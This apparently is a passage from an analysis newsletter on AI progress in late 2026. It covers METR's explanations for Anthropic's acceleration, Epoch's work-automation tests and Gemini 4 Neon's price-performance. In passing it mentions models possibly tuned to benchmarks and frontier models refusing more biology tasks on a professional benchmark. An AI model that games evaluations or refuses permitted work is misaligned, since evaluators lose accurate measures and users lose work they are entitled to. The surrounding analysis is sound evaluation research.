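METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic began scaling up compute more quickly than before, but not dprkay's interpretation that compute increased in a single large step with Mythos.

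### Tuned tests, late reasoning and AI-assisted research

Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, either on purpose or because its researchers look at those scores every day. The public ECI is a useful check because Epoch runs it and it excludes Anthropic's private tests. Fable 5 scored 161 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a pace of 31 points a year, or about 24 if 3 of the 13 points came from refitting the scale. Two models are too few for a trend, but the pace is clearly above the public frontier's 14 points a year, so the speed-up is not confined to private tests. It could still come partly from tuning to public tests.

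In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each lab's own frontier on the public ECI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab's rate was about constant before and after its doubling. The industry frontier never reached four times its original pace, as it might have if the two doublings had different causes whose effects combined. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that observers mistook its delayed catch-up for AI accelerating its own development.

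This would also explain why METR's estimate of the ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs. If OpenAI's models were already on the faster trend before October 2025, adding them would raise the baseline and shrink the ratio.

METR favors AI-assisted research as the explanation for the current pace. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasoning for the 80% has been redacted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts the 80% into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them said it was probably the biggest factor.

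Whether AI help is large enough to double the pace of progress depends on how much progress extra research labour produces. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much labour a doubling would require. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each contributed half of the old pace. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

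Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In April, when a similar poll gave a factor of four, Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40, which is well above 12. So the polls support METR's explanation only if that calculation was too pessimistic.

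Even within one company, the growth rate depends on the measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Self-reported speed rose 12-fold, while the rate of capability growth rose 1.9-fold. Faster work may not speed up capability growth equally, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to write instead of two days may still wait a week for computing time, and experiments that are quick to write can still fail.

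More data could distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning, its progress should continue at the new rate. If AI is speeding up research, each generation of AI should help more than the last, and the trend should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects the trend has already steepened, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about 2 times now, but acknowledges that the margins of error are large enough that this could be noise.

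### A tie on the ECI, a 17-point gap at work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied for first place on the ECI, but on tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant context and use tools, and people grade the results against the standard Epoch sets for its staff. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the paper's tasks.

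If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's did not change. On the ECI, OpenAI's best model gained about 5 points over the same two generations. Someone who saw only the first measure would conclude that OpenAI had stalled, while someone who saw only the ECI would conclude that it was advancing quickly.

Kan and colleagues offer a guess that would explain why OpenAI gained less than Anthropic. They find OpenAI's newest models very capable but unpleasant to work with, and suspect the cause is heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor training examples. Such a model could excel at problems with a checkable answer and still write reports that nobody wants to use. The general reasons that Hong and colleagues give for the gap between benchmarks and work, such as easily graded tasks and training for the test, don't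 explain the difference between the two labs.

That explanation is incomplete, because the order reverses on GDPx, which also consists of professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% there and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, despite Astra's weakness in software engineering. With 206 tasks, the gap is smaller than its standard error of nearly 4 points, if each task is scored as pass or fail. GDPx therefore cannot show that Astra is better, but it doesn't support a large lead for Fable either. Epoch's result may apply only to the kind of research and writing that Epoch does, not to professional work in general.

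An average of 82% also makes the models sound closer to a human employee than they are. None of the six models in Hong's November test met the employee standard on any task. The percentage measures how much of the grading scheme a model satisfied, and a research report that satisfies four-fifths of it can still be unusable if the missing fifth includes the main finding. Models did struggle to pick out key findings. They also reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models came closest to the employee standard, reaching the level of a contractor in the analysis of a data centre.

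### Third place at half the cost

Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On the same firm's coding-agent tests, it scored about as well as Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at roughly half the cost per task.

A model in third place doesn't change a chart of the highest score, so by that measure Google's Neon did not advance the frontier. On a chart of score against cost, the same launch was a large advance for anyone buying a coding agent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score halved about every five months. If coding follows a similar trend, half the cost equals about five months of ordinary price decline.

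The advantage shrinks on harder work. Neon came sixth on GDPx with 10.1%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9%, but that difference is far too small to be meaningful on 206 tasks. Kan and colleagues conclude that Google is still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic in almost every field they test. OpenAI's models also make up nearly all of the price-performance frontier on GDPx, with one cheap DeepSeek model at the bottom end.

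If Neon also cost half as much per attempt as Fable 5.2 on GDPx, each solved task would cost only about 19% less, because Neon would solve 10.1% of tasks and Fable 16.4%. The success rate matters more when leading models fail at most of a job. When they all do it well, as with much everyday programming, the choice between them comes down to price. Kan and colleagues think this is why Neon is popular on social media, where few users set problems hard enough to show that it lags behind the leading models.

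Neon did come first in biology on GDPx. The likely reason is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the tasks.
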